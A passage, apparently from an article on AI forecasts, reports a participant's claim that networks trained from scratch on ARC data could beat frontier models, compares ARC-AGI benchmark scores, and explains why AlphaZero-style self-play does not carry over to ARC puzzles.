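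The second forecast came in the September discussion, where mvakde expressed a belief that training from scratch could beat today's frontier models. When asked to clarify, mvakde said the claim was unproven and applied to a specific task, with a network trained only on ARC data. OpenAI's GPT-6, released that month, scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, while the best small models trained from scratch have reached about 66% on ARC-AGI-1's public tasks and 36% on ARC-AGI-2. For general ability, mvakde agreed that training without human data can't compete today, but hoped that someone would find an equivalent of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero could generate unlimited practice because the rules of those games determine who has won. For a new ARC puzzle, a solver has only about three worked examples and no comparable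 rules for checking its answer.
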